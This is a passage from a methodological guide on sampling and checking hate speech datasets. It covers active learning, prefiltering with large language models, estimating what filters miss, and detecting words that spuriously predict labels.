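Teams sometimes use both rules in turn. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, had too few negative and neutral comments. The researchers ran a fine-tuned Llama model over 50,000 random comments from each news channel. For each of the two scarce classes, they sent annotators the 150 comments per channel that the model most confidently put in that class, 900 in all. This improved the model, especially on neutral comments. They then switched to margin sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling that picks posts whose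 two most likely classes have nearly equal scores.

### A test on Nigerian tweets

*NaijaHate* is a better test of active learning, because Tonneau and colleagues applied the method to 100 million random tweets and checked the classifiers on a representative sample. They fine-tuned a BERT model on their keyword sample of 1,607 tweets, used it to score the 100 million, had annotators label 100 of the highest-ranked, added these to the training data and repeated the process. After 25 rounds, they had 2,405 tweets on which at least two of three annotators agreed.

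Tonneau and colleagues call this certainty sampling, but they also sampled lower-ranked tweets. In each round they took equal numbers from five bands of the ranking: the top 1,000 tweets, the next 9,000, and so on down to rank 10 million. A fifth of each batch therefore came from tweets ranked between 1 million and 10 million. Keywords still influenced the selection, because in the first 10 rounds they considered only tweets that named one of the groups on their list.

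| Sample | Hateful share | Hateful tweets without a query word | Posts to label for 1,000 hateful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 33% | 7.5% | 3,000 |
| Active learning | 25% | 72.5% | 4,000 |
| Random | 0.16% | 93.8% | 625,000 |

Active learning needed about a third more labels per hateful tweet, but it found far more of the hate that the word list missed. The 7.5% is odd, since every tweet in the keyword sample should contain a query word. Tonneau and colleagues probably counted only some of their query words, perhaps the 89 hate words but not the group names. If so, some of the tweets in the 72.5% and 93.8% name a group, and those figures overstate how much a search for group names would miss.

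To test whether the variety helped, Tonneau and colleagues cut the keyword sample and the active learning sample to the same size and mix of classes, trained several models on each, and tested them on random tweets. Average precision was consistently higher after training on the active learning sample, and the gain was largest for models with no prior training on African text. They attributed the gain to more diverse hateful examples. But the harmless examples also differed, because a classifier had wrongly ranked most of those in the active learning sample as likely to be hateful. Such examples are useful for training, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the more diverse hateful examples.

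They used three test sets. The first was a held-out tenth of the keyword and active learning samples. For the second, they applied pooling to 100 million new random tweets. Each of ten models contributed 200 high-scoring tweets, and half of the pooled tweets were hateful. The third was the random sample of about 30,000 tweets.

| Test set | Hateful share | Average precision, mean over models |
|---|---|---|
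| Held-out tweets | about 28% | 74 |
| Pooled high-scoring tweets | 50% | 82 |
| Random tweets | 0.16% | 21 |

The best models reached about 34 on the random tweets. Much of the drop comes from the rarity of hateful tweets, which lowers precision for any classifier. A score of 21 is still far above chance, since a random ranking would score about 0.16. The random sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so the scores on it are rough, but sampling error is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 50 points. The pooled test set also leaves out any hateful tweet that all ten models ranked low.

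The ranking is still useful for finding hateful posts. The 1% of tweets that the best classifier scored highest contained about 60% of the hateful ones. About one in ten tweets in that 1% was hateful, 60 times the rate in a random sample. Annotators would have to read ten times as many tweets to find 76% of the hateful ones instead of 60%.

### Prefiltering with a large language model

A large language model can sort posts using a question in plain words, without any training examples. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility towards immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German parties. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, whether each of 277,902 comments discussed immigration, migrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or related policies. This left 25,974 comments, or 9%.

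The filter selected comments by topic, leaving hostility to be judged later. This was sensible because people agree more about topic than about hostility. Crowd workers later answered two questions about each comment, and they agreed clearly more on whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy than on whether it portrayed them negatively. A topic filter also keeps harmless comments about immigration in the pool, so the word "refugee" alone is not enough to predict the label.

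Hakimi and colleagues then compared ways of labelling the pool. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 of these for training and the other 1,200, which had several labels each, for testing and validation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool by answering the same two questions, and counted a comment as hostile only if both answers were yes. The researchers trained four German or multilingual classifiers on each set of labels, and the scores below are averages over the four.

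| Labels by | How chosen | Number | Labelling cost | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | At random | 530 | $44 | 69.1 |
| Crowd workers | Uncertainty sampling | 530 | $44 | 70.7 |
| Crowd workers | All available | 3,800 | $316 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | At random | 530 | $0.57 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Uncertainty sampling | 530 | $0.57 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Same 3,800 comments | 3,800 | $4.10 | 73.9 |
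| GPT-5.2 | Whole pool except test comments | 24,774 | $28 | 75.0 |

Running the filter cost another $6. A crowd label cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. Classifiers trained on the same 3,800 comments performed about equally well with either type of label. Training on the whole pool, labelled by GPT-5.2, gave better results than the crowd labels for three of the four classifiers and worse results for the fourth. When Qwen3.5, an open model, labelled the pool instead, the classifiers only matched those trained on crowd labels.

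GPT-5.2 flagged 30% of the pool as anti-immigrant when the task was worded as a single question, but 22% when it was worded as two. People had judged most of the extra comments harmless. On the topic of the welfare state, the model had been treating negative comments that mentioned immigration as hostile, even when their target was a policy.

The comparison probably favours GPT-5.2 slightly. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2's own single-question labels to help choose the 5,000 comments for human labelling, so that 40% would be ones it had labelled hostile. The test set therefore has extra comments of the kind GPT-5.2 tends to label hostile. But the crowd rejected about half of those labels, and Qwen3.5, which had no part in choosing the comments, also did at least as well as the crowd at scale, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

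### Why active learning gained nothing in that pool

Hakimi and colleagues tried four active learning strategies, with crowd labels and with labels from each language model, and none reliably beat random choice. Uncertainty sampling came closest. It ranked first or joint first in 10 of 12 comparisons of average score over the whole course of labelling, but its average lead over random choice was only about one point. Strategies that selected for variety sometimes did worse than random choice.

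This is consistent with *NaijaHate*, because the two teams used active learning for different purposes. Between 22% and 32% of comments in the TikTok pool were hostile, depending on the labelling model and the prompt. A random sample of 500 would therefore contain over 100 hostile examples, compared with an expected one on Nigerian Twitter. The Llama filter had already raised the share of hostile comments, which is the task active learning is most useful for. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to unfiltered pools.

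The studies also used different baselines. Tonneau and colleagues compared active learning with a narrow keyword sample, while Hakimi and colleagues compared it with a random draw from an already varied pool. Active learning could beat the first baseline but only tie with the second. Hakimi and colleagues also did not test certainty sampling, the rule that Tonneau and colleagues used.

Most earlier tests fall between these extremes. *Is More Data Better?* (2022) rebuilt two abuse datasets so that 5%, 10% or 50% of the posts were abusive. Even 5% is about 30 times the rate on Nigerian Twitter. Active learning is likely to be worth the extra work when a team has to search a huge, unfiltered collection, but a team with a good prefilter can probably skip it.

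### Estimating what a filter misses

Any filter divides a collection into posts it keeps and posts it rejects, and the rejected pile is usually much larger. Even a tiny share of hateful posts there can add up to a lot. The remedy is to draw a random sample from the rejected posts, label it, and scale up:

hateful posts missed ≈ rejected posts × (hateful posts in the sample ÷ sample size)

Hakimi and colleagues did this with 500 of the comments that Llama had rejected. None referred to immigration, so none was hostile. A result of zero does not show that the filter missed nothing, because a sample of 500 can easily contain no hostile comments if they are rare enough. The largest share p that is still reasonably compatible with zero finds in n posts solves

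(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. For n = 500, the 95% upper bound is about 0.6%. (This treats the sample as a simple random one. Hakimi and colleagues stratified it by party, which may change the figure slightly.) The filter rejected 251,928 comments, so it could have missed up to about 1,500 hostile ones. GPT-5.2 found 5,651 in the pool. In the worst case, then, the filter lost about a fifth of the hostile comments.

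A larger sample would tighten the bound cheaply. Showing that the filter kept at least 95% of the hostile comments means showing that it missed fewer than about 300, or 0.12% of the rejected comments. That would take labels for about 2,500 rejected comments, none of them hostile, and would cost about $200 at the crowd workers' rate.

GPT-5.2 also did the checking, and it misses some comments that people would call hostile. Crowd workers labelled 22.8% of a set of 5,000 comments as hostile. GPT-5.2 labelled 28.1% of the same comments as hostile and agreed with the crowd on 82.6%, so it missed roughly 300 of the 1,140 comments that the crowd called hostile, or about a quarter. If it missed the same share of hostile comments in the rejected sample, the upper bound rises from 1,500 to about 2,000.

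The true miss rate on rejected comments may well be higher. Llama and GPT-5.2 both received the text without the video, so both could classify a remark about sending "them" home, posted under a video on asylum, as off-topic. If both models make the same mistake, comparing their results will not reveal it. People should label the rejected sample, preferably with the context available, and Hakimi and colleagues agree that human labels would strengthen their check.

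### How the selecting model shapes the dataset

Choosing posts by a model's score filters on text alone, so, like a keyword filter, it doesn't distort the probability that a post is hateful given its text. Even a badly biased model's false alarms do little harm. For example, if a team selected tweets with the classifier that had learned to flag football, annotators would get many harmless tweets about matches. Labelling them would waste money, but the next classifier would learn from those labels that football is not a sign of hate.

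Annotators never see hateful posts that no model scores highly, which leaves lasting gaps in the dataset. These gaps can come from the older datasets, the seed posts, or what a language model has learned to treat as hate.

Mandl and colleagues organised HASOC 2020, a competition on detecting hate speech in English, German and Hindi. To avoid hand-made word lists, they trained a deliberately weak classifier on data from earlier competitions and ran it over an archive of tweets from May 2019. They kept every tweet it flagged as hateful, plus a random 5% of the rest. In German it flagged only about 150 of 12,500 tweets a day, so they had to process the whole month.

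Mandl and colleagues used a classifier instead of a list of hate words to choose which tweets to label. Annotators put 1,856 of the English training tweets in the combined class of hateful, offensive and profane posts. Of these, 1,377 (74%) were merely profane and 158 (9%) were hate speech. The classifier used only word frequencies, and swear words were probably the most useful words in the earlier data, so it behaved rather like a list of swear words.

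The best F1 in the competition was between 0.51 and 0.53 in each language, which the organisers took as a sign that the task is hard. But the two English classes were nearly equal in size, so guessing would have scored about 0.50. The 40 teams could barely beat guessing, which is strange because three-quarters of the positive class is swearing. Faulty labels or scoring seem at least as likely an explanation as difficult posts, so the low scores are poor evidence that the new sampling method produced a harder or less biased test.

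Active learning doesn't rely on the older datasets, but it needs seed examples, and when hate is rare these usually come from a keyword search. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether active learning can correct for lopsided seeds. They looked for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of about 31,600 comments. Each run started with 100 labelled comments, 50 of them hateful, and all 50 attacked Muslims. They then measured how much of the hate against other religious groups the final classifier found in 63 test comments.

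Uncertainty sampling found 2%, and random choice did better. Silcock and Löwe's explanation is that the first classifier learns only the kind of hate in its seeds and confidently scores other kinds as harmless. Uncertainty sampling selects only posts with middling scores, so it never selects those other kinds for labeling.

Discriminative active learning, which does not use the hate scores, was the best of the eight strategies for this purpose. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones and selects the posts that look least like those already labelled. The final classifier then found 55% of the hate against the other groups. Its overall F1 was not significantly below that of the strategy with the highest F1, so F1 alone would not have shown the difference in how much of this hate the classifiers found. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy, so none of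 these classifiers was good. On a second task, sorting news articles by topic, nearly every strategy recovered the missing subject.

Silcock and Löwe did not test certainty sampling, which should in principle be at least as prone to this problem, since it selects posts that resemble the hateful seeds. *NaijaHate* got better results, perhaps because its seeds covered a dozen groups and its batches included posts from well down the ranking. Tonneau and colleagues noticed while labelling that Nigerian tweets also attacked South Africans, British people and men, none of whom were on their list. A count of tweets without query words does not show how much of the hate against these groups active learning found.

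Language models can choose posts without seeds or older datasets, but their choices depend on what they have learned to treat as abuse. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, on sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. It flagged too many comments about gender in general, including religious advice on modest dress. Giving it the annotators' definition reduced this over-flagging but did not eliminate it.

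A model that over-flags one kind of post can still miss another. GPT-5.2 flagged more of the German comments than the crowd did, but missed about a quarter of those the crowd called hostile. Over-flagging is therefore not a reliable safeguard for *ToxiREX* (2026), which annotated only the roughly 10% of discussion threads that GPT-4o had called toxic, on the assumption that a model biased towards "toxic" would keep most of the toxicity, including the implicit kind.

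Bazaid and Zubiaga addressed this problem by sampling both comments that a model classified as sexist and comments that it did not. They ran a small language model over 77,603 comments, and it classified 16.8% as sexist. They drew only 41.9% of their annotation sample from those comments and the rest from comments classified as unclear or not sexist. This requires more labels per sexist comment, but it includes sexist comments that the model missed. It also lets researchers estimate how many the model missed. About 64,600 comments were classified as unclear or not sexist, so if annotators judged 3% of those sampled to be sexist, the model would have missed about 1,900.

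Scaling up like this works only if the team records the rate at which it sampled each group of posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga raised the share of flagged comments in later batches, so each batch needs its own rate. Silcock and Löwe point out that statistical corrections for a classifier's errors similarly require every post to have had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A keyword search gives posts without a query word no chance of selection. A strict score threshold does the same to posts below it, unless the team also draws some of them at random.

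## Checking a dataset for words that give the label away

A team that has labelled its posts can find many spurious cues before it trains a classifier for real use. The easiest check is to count words. The team can also train weak classifiers on only a small part of each post, or split the data so that the test posts differ from the training posts in some chosen way. These two checks take more work than counting words, but none of the three needs a large model.

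The team should remove duplicate posts before counting anything. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) found duplicates in all four datasets they examined. Founta and colleagues' dataset contained 10,911 duplicates, and some tweets had more than 100 copies. Duplicates make the words in them look like strong cues, and copies that appear in both the training and held-out data inflate the held-out score. Many of the duplicates differed only in their links, so a team should replace links and user names with placeholders before looking for duplicates.

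### Ranking words by their link to the label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) put "commentator" and "football" near the top for the 2016 tweets, but it takes no account of how often a word occurs, so a raw PMI list starts with typing errors and stray names that occur once, in an abusive post. Researchers usually drop words below some minimum count, which they choose arbitrarily. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test instead:

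z = (p̂ − p0) ÷ √(p0(1 − p0) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p0 is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation from p0. So z is the number of standard errors between p̂ and p0.

For "Jew" in the Warner dataset, p̂ is 0.80, p0 is 0.143 and n is 256. The standard error is √(0.143 × 0.857 ÷ 256), or 0.0219. This makes z 0.657 ÷ 0.0219, or about 30. The table compares "Jew" with three invented words in the same dataset.

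| Word | Occurrences | Share in abusive posts | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jew" | 256 | 80% | 2.5 | 30 |
| Typing error | 1 | 100% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Rare name | 5 | 100% | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Very common word | 2,000 | 18.5% | 0.4 | 5.4 |

PMI ranks the typing error above "Jew", while z ranks them correctly. But z grows with the square root of n, so a very common word can get a high z from a tiny difference. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, left out words such as "the" and "of" for this reason. The z score is best for deciding whether a link is real, and p̂ or PMI for judging how strong it is. Words with a large negative z matter too, because a classifier may use them as evidence that a post is harmless.

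Gardner and colleagues set p0 to one divided by the number of labels, which suits a dataset with equal classes, but hate speech datasets seldom have equal classes. With p0 = 0.5, a word unrelated to abuse that occurred 256 times in the Warner dataset would get a z of about −11. The overall share of abusive posts is a better value for p0. It matches a looser version of the requirement that Eisenstein (2022) discusses in *Informativeness and Invariance*, in which a word only has to be independent of the label.

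In a dataset with thousands of words, some will look linked to the label by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, and at the 1% significance level chance alone would flag about 280 of them. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving a level of about 0.00000036 per word, or a z-score of about 5.

The rare name in the table passes that threshold but shouldn't, because the z-statistic relies on an approximation that fails for small counts. The exact probability that all five occurrences fall in abusive posts is 0.143⁵, or 0.00006, which is more than 100 times too large to pass. For rare words, a team should calculate the exact binomial probability. A word that occurs only in abusive posts then has to occur at least eight times to pass this threshold.

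The test also treats every occurrence as independent. If the 256 mentions of "Jew" came from 64 posts with four mentions each, the effective sample size would be closer to n = 64, and z would be 15. Counting each word once per post fixes this, and counting it once per author is safer when a few accounts wrote much of the data.

Collecting more posts by the same method does not remove a link between a word and a label. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a collector throws away a fraction r of the examples that pair a certain word with one of two labels. If the word has no real link to either label, its share under the other label settles at 1 ÷ (2 − r) as examples are added, which is 67% when r is 0.5, while z keeps rising. A larger dataset will therefore have more words above the threshold than a smaller one collected in the same way, so the number of flagged words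 is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

Lists of single words also miss cues of several words. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, used a program to derive a grammar from nine hate speech datasets and looked for sentence patterns linked to the hateful label. They found neutral patterns such as "Trump is" and "The wall is". Each dataset had its own patterns, but neutral identity terms were linked to hate in nearly all the datasets. Counting pairs and triples of words finds many of these patterns without a grammar, though it means correcting for many more statistical tests.

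### Training deliberately weak classifiers

Ranking words one at a time can miss the combined effect of many weak cues. Researchers can measure that effect with a weak baseline, a classifier trained on a version of the data with nearly everything a reader would need to recognise hate removed. If the classifier still does well, what remains in the data predicts the labels.

| What the classifier sees | What a high score suggests |
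|---|---|
| Only the query words in each post | The label follows from the search term that found the post |
| Only the hashtags | Tags used for collection still mark the class |
| Only the author's name | A few accounts supply most of one class |
| Only the source, such as the forum or the search | The classes come from different places |
| All the words, in shuffled order | Vocabulary alone is enough |
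| Part of the input, such as the thread without the reply | The topic predicts the label |

The natural lower limit is the majority-class score, which a classifier gets by always predicting the most common label. It must use the same metric as the scores it is compared with. In the two-word example of a keyword-filtered dataset ("design B"), never flagging anything is 78% accurate, but its macro F1 is only 44. The rule "flag word a" gets a macro F1 of 79. Suppose a quick classifier that sees the full text gets 85. The rule then closes (79 − 44) ÷ (85 − 44), or about 85%, of the gap between the majority-class score and the full-text classifier's score.

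A forum's name gives a classifier no information about what a post says, so a source-only score clearly above the majority-class score is already a warning sign. The same applies to an author-only score if the classifier will later be used on other people's posts. A hypothetical rule that looked only at three accounts, which Arango and colleagues applied to the 2016 tweets, beat two real classifiers. Query words, by contrast, can legitimately predict the label to some extent because some of them are slurs. If they close more than about half of the distance, the team should find out which words are responsible.

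Two papers have run this kind of check on the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much a given type of model can learn about the labels from the text. It trains the model once on the posts and once on blank inputs, which teach it only how common each label is. It then compares the log probabilities, in bits, that the two versions give to the correct labels of held-out posts. BERT could extract 0.724 bits from the full tweets. With every word removed except 50 potentially offensive ones, mostly racist and homophobic slurs, it could still extract 0.490 bits, or 68%. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) used another model and its own list of offensive words, and got 0.563 of 0.649 bits, or 87%.

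These shares are less alarming than they look, because they partly reflect the labels. Most tweets in this dataset are labelled "offensive", and a list of offensive words should predict that label. A fairer test for hate speech would drop the "neither" tweets and measure how well the list separates hateful tweets from merely offensive ones.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues turn the question into pass-or-fail tests for a dataset. One test requires the offensive words to carry some information about the label, since profanity should predict some hate speech. Another requires the full text to add information about the label beyond what the offensive words carry. The tweets pass the second test if the threshold is 0.01 bits but fail if it is 0.1 bits, so a team should fix the threshold before it sees the result.

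Shuffling the words of each post removes word order but keeps the vocabulary. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, BERT kept 92% to 95% of the usable information after shuffling. In a hate speech dataset, a small loss from shuffling does not prove a fault, because readers can often recognise explicit abuse from its words in any order. But a dataset with such a small loss cannot be used to test whether a classifier can distinguish an insult from a quoted insult, or tell who is attacking whom.

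Testing part of the input can also reveal such clues. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, so neither sentence should predict the label alone. The first was useless alone, but the second gave about half of the usable information, because the crowd workers who wrote the second sentences had habits of phrasing that gave the label away. The equivalent test for a dataset of replies is to hide the reply and show only the thread. If the thread predicts the label well, some threads are so one-sided that a classifier need not read the reply.

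One of the checks Benjamin Heinzerling proposed in The Gradient is to give every post a random label and then run the whole procedure unchanged, from preparing the data to scoring. The score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, information about the test labels is leaking into training. This check would very probably have exposed the errors behind the scores of 93 and 94 on the 2016 tweets, since both procedures let the classifier memorise test labels, and it can memorise random ones too. Several runs with random labels also show how much a score varies by luck, which helps in judging whether a weak baseline beats the majority class.

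### Splitting the data differently

A grouped split keeps each query word, author and event in either the training set or the test set, while a random split puts the same ones in both.

- **By query word.** All posts that contain one query word go into the test set, and the classifier trains on the rest. The team repeats this for every query word and drops posts that match two of them.
- **By author.** Each author's posts stay on one side.
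- **By event or time.** The classifier trains on posts from the earlier part of the collection period and takes its test on the later part, or on a different event.

The score will usually fall when the test query words are absent from training, but only part of the fall is due to spurious cues. The classifier may also have fewer training posts, or a test set with a different share of hateful ones, as when Arango and colleagues split the 2016 tweets by user. A random split with the same number of training posts and the same class shares is a better comparison. Suppose macro F1 is 80 on the ordinary random split, 76 on the matched one and 60 when the query words are missing. Then 16 of the 20 points are due to the missing words and whatever came with them.

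Part of that 16-point drop still comes from losing real evidence. If the held-out word is a slur, the classifier has no training examples of it used as an insult, so it loses a good cue along with any bad ones. Separate results for each word help distinguish these effects. A large drop for "immigrant" suggests that the classifier had learned how people talk in one debate, while a large drop for an uncommon slur may only show that the classifier needs examples of it.

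A small drop is reassuring only about what the team held out. The football words in the 2016 tweets probably came from one account's retweets and matched none of the 17 query words, so a split by query word would have left them in both the training and test sets. A split by author would have kept them in one set. But a split by author isn't always workable. In the same dataset, one account is behind nearly all the racist tweets, so moving it to the test set leaves almost no racist tweets to train on.

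Splitting a dataset by time needs a long collection period. Founta and colleagues gathered their tweets over eleven days, and the news changes little in that time. Ramponi and Tonelli cite earlier research in which held-out scores overstated how well hate speech classifiers perform on later posts, so a team that collects over months should keep the date of each post.

### Deciding which links are spurious

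These checks find links between words and labels, but people have to decide which of them are faults. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that in a problem that requires understanding language, every link between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which usually appears in favourable film reviews but can be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They call tasks in which no single word is informative "competency problems". They accept that the link with "amazing" is useful for sorting real reviews, but they want to test whether a machine understands how people express an opinion.

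For hate speech, this means even a slur should appear equally often in hateful and harmless posts. That would make sense for a test set that checks whether a classifier can recognise quotation, reclaimed use and counter speech. It makes less sense for training a moderation tool, because slurs are evidence of hate on most platforms and a tool that ignored them would be worse.

Other researchers doubt that a dataset can meet the strict standard, under which no single word gives any information about the label. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that this happens only when several probabilities balance exactly, which they almost never do in ordinary text. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that pairs of words can still predict the label after single words are balanced. Their toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" positive,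 and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. Serrano and colleagues saw something similar in real data. When they reweighted training examples to weaken thousands of links between words and labels, links between word pairs and labels became stronger.

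Eisenstein's alternative is to look for words that are linked to the label but could be changed without changing it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two probabilities. Necessity is the probability that the label changes when another word that fits the sentence replaces this one. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word to a text that lacks it produces the label. In film reviews, a director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model should use it together with its context.

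Their examples come from other tasks, but the two questions work well for hate speech. Replacing "football" with "tennis" in a sexist tweet leaves it sexist, and adding "football" to a harmless tweet leaves it harmless. An identity term, like "not", can be necessary to the label but is seldom sufficient. Replacing "Jews" with "executives" in a claim that Jews control the media stops the post from being hate speech, because it no longer attacks a group that the definition protects, but adding "Jews" to a harmless sentence seldom makes it hateful. A slur is often necessary and often close to sufficient, with quotation and reclaimed use as the main exceptions.

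### Ramponi and Tonelli's categories

Ramponi and Tonelli hand-sorted words linked to the hateful label, using datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the forum Stormfront. They chose datasets whose makers had avoided plain keyword searches, and they counted only attacks on protected groups as hateful. For each platform they calculated the PMI between the hateful label and each token (a whole word or a piece of one, as split by BERT). They rescaled the values, averaged them over the four platforms and kept the 200 tokens with the highest averages.

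Two annotators then sorted the tokens into four categories by marking whether each one was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity. They saw five example posts per token. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed the disputed cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| | Refers to an identity | Does not |
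|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "stupid", "disgusting", "kill", swear words |
| Spurious | "muslim", "gay", "women", "jews" | "people", "country", "kids", "streets" |

The annotators agreed that about 120 of the 200 tokens were spurious. About 40 of those were identity terms, and many of the rest were word endings such as "-ing". Avoiding keyword searches had not removed spurious links between words and labels. The tokens most typical of hate were mainly about race on Stormfront and religion on Gab, and were more mixed on Reddit and Twitter.

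Some of the sorting is debatable. Their list marks "kill" as authentic but "murdered", "genocide" and "burn" as spurious. Calling identity terms spurious also fits poorly with the test of necessity, since hate speech needs a target. "Spurious" is best read as a warning that the word alone doesn't prove a post is hateful. When Ramponi and Tonelli hid identity terms from a classifier, it raised fewer false alarms but usually scored somewhat lower on data from other platforms.

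Averaging over platforms helps find words that are linked to hate everywhere, but it ranks cues peculiar to one dataset, such as "RT", lower. A team checking its own data needs those cues most, so it should read its own list as well as the average. Zhang, Chen and Yang remove a feature from a post and measure how far the hateful probability falls, both for a classifier trained on one dataset and on average for classifiers trained on each of the nine. The feature's relative spuriousness is the first fall minus the second. If removing "Trump is" lowered the probability by 0.40 for one classifier and by 0.05 on average, the value would be 0.35. An identity term that misleads all nine classifiers would score near zero, because the measure finds only faults that datasets do not share, so Zhang, Chen and Yang treat identity terms separately.

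### A written statement of the linked words

Ramponi and Tonelli propose that everyone who publishes a dataset should add a lexical artifacts statement to its documentation. It has three parts:

1. **Top lexical artifacts:** at least ten of the tokens most strongly linked to each class of interest, in order, with their scores if possible.
2. **Class definitions:** the exact definition of each class, because a different definition produces different labels and therefore different linked words.
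3. **Methods and resources:** the measure used, any preprocessing and removal of duplicates, and links to the code and the full list.

Their software produces the list automatically. In their example for the Reddit dataset, the two highest-scoring tokens are fragments of an insult for disabled people (1.00 and 0.91), and "gay" (0.79) and "women" (0.76) are also in the top ten. Readers can see from the list that a classifier trained on this data may treat a mention of gay people as a sign of hate.

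The template would be more useful if it gave counts with the scores, because a reader of the example cannot tell whether a link is based on 2,000 posts or 20. Whole words would be easier to read than fragments. The statement should also include the query words and mark any that appear in the list. Adding the results of the weak baselines and grouped splits would take only a few more lines, and would cover cues that a list of words cannot show, such as the author or the source.

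## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on those words

Counting words shows which ones predict the label in a dataset, but only tests on the trained classifier show which of them it uses as shortcuts. The easiest tests need only the classifier's predictions on held-out posts. Stronger tests need newly written posts or edited copies of existing posts.

### Comparing errors with and without a query word

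In the simplest test, a team splits its held-out posts into those that contain a query word and those that don't. For each part, it calculates the share of hateful posts that the classifier misses and the share of harmless posts that it flags. Unlike precision and F1, these error rates do not depend on how common hate is in each part. A classifier that relies on query words will miss more of the hateful posts that lack them and flag more of the harmless posts that contain them. In the pooled tweets of Rahman and colleagues, BERT missed a larger share of the hateful tweets without query words than of those with them.

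The same comparison works for a single suspicious word. Suppose 200 harmless held-out posts mention football and the classifier flags 30 of them (15%), while it flags 72 (4%) of the 1,800 harmless posts that don't. A two-proportion z-test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p1 − p2) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))

Here p is the share flagged across both groups, 102 of 2,000 or 5.1%, and z is about 6.7, far too large to be due to chance. The word may still not be the cause, because people who write about football may also swear more, and the classifier may be reacting to the swearing.

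Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, applied the split to the datasets of Founta and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues, and to AbuseEval, which was collected by searching for phrases that are not offensive in themselves, such as "you are" and "gun control". They sorted the posts in all three datasets into abuse (including hate speech), merely offensive language and normal speech. They counted as keywords 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words.

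| Dataset | Posts | Posts with a keyword | Abuse without a keyword | Normal posts with a keyword | BERT's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 14,100 | 15% | 74% | 6% | 0.63 |
| Davidson 2017 | 24,783 | 99% | 2% | 96% | 0.75 |
| Founta | 99,996 | 32% | 46% | 8% | 0.74 |

Yin and Zubiaga call a dataset keyword-intensive if many of its posts contain a keyword, and keyword-dependent if the presence of a keyword is strongly linked to the label. The Davidson tweets are the most intensive but the least dependent, and the Founta tweets are the most dependent. Yin and Zubiaga measured dependence with a chi-squared statistic, which grows with the size of the dataset. Dividing it by the number of posts gives 0.57 for Founta, 0.13 for AbuseEval and 0.02 for Davidson, which leaves the order unchanged.

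They then trained BERT on each dataset. On all three, it tended to label posts without a keyword as normal, even when the annotators had called them abusive. It also flagged normal posts that contained a keyword, most often on Founta and least often on Davidson. Missing abuse without keywords was the more frequent error. When abuse did contain a keyword, BERT often labelled it as merely offensive.

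Yin and Zubiaga attribute the low number of false alarms on the Davidson tweets to low keyword dependence, which they say results from instructing labellers not to judge a tweet by single words. The word list may also contribute. A tweet with a keyword is about as likely to be normal in the Davidson dataset (16%) as in Founta's (17%), but some Hatebase terms are ordinary words such as "bird". A classifier could avoid many false alarms by learning which listed words are harmless, without learning to recognise a harmless use of a slur.

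Scores fell when Yin and Zubiaga tested the classifiers on other datasets. The one trained on the Davidson tweets dropped from 0.75 to 0.63 on Founta and 0.48 on AbuseEval. Abuse without keywords remained the hardest to classify. They report that the Davidson classifier did better on keyword-free abuse and offence in Founta's data than the Founta classifier did in Davidson's. That comparison is shaky because the Davidson dataset has only 49 abusive or offensive tweets without a keyword. Differences in definitions and labelling may also explain some of the drop in scores, as in other cross-dataset tests.

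The Davidson figures also show a limit of the test. If nearly every post in a dataset contains a query word, there are almost no posts without one to use for comparison. The team has to collect some first, or compare individual words with one another.

### Dividing a score among the words

Attribution methods divide a classifier's score for a post among the words in that post, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues' heat maps divided the score for "horse" among an image's pixels. Three such methods are common.

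Occlusion removes each word in turn and records how far the score falls. It is easy to run on any classifier, but it can overlook words that do the same job. Suppose a harmless tweet contains both "football" and "commentator", and a classifier trained on the 2016 tweets gives it these scores:

| Words left in the tweet | Score for "hateful" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| "Football" but not "commentator" | 0.85 |
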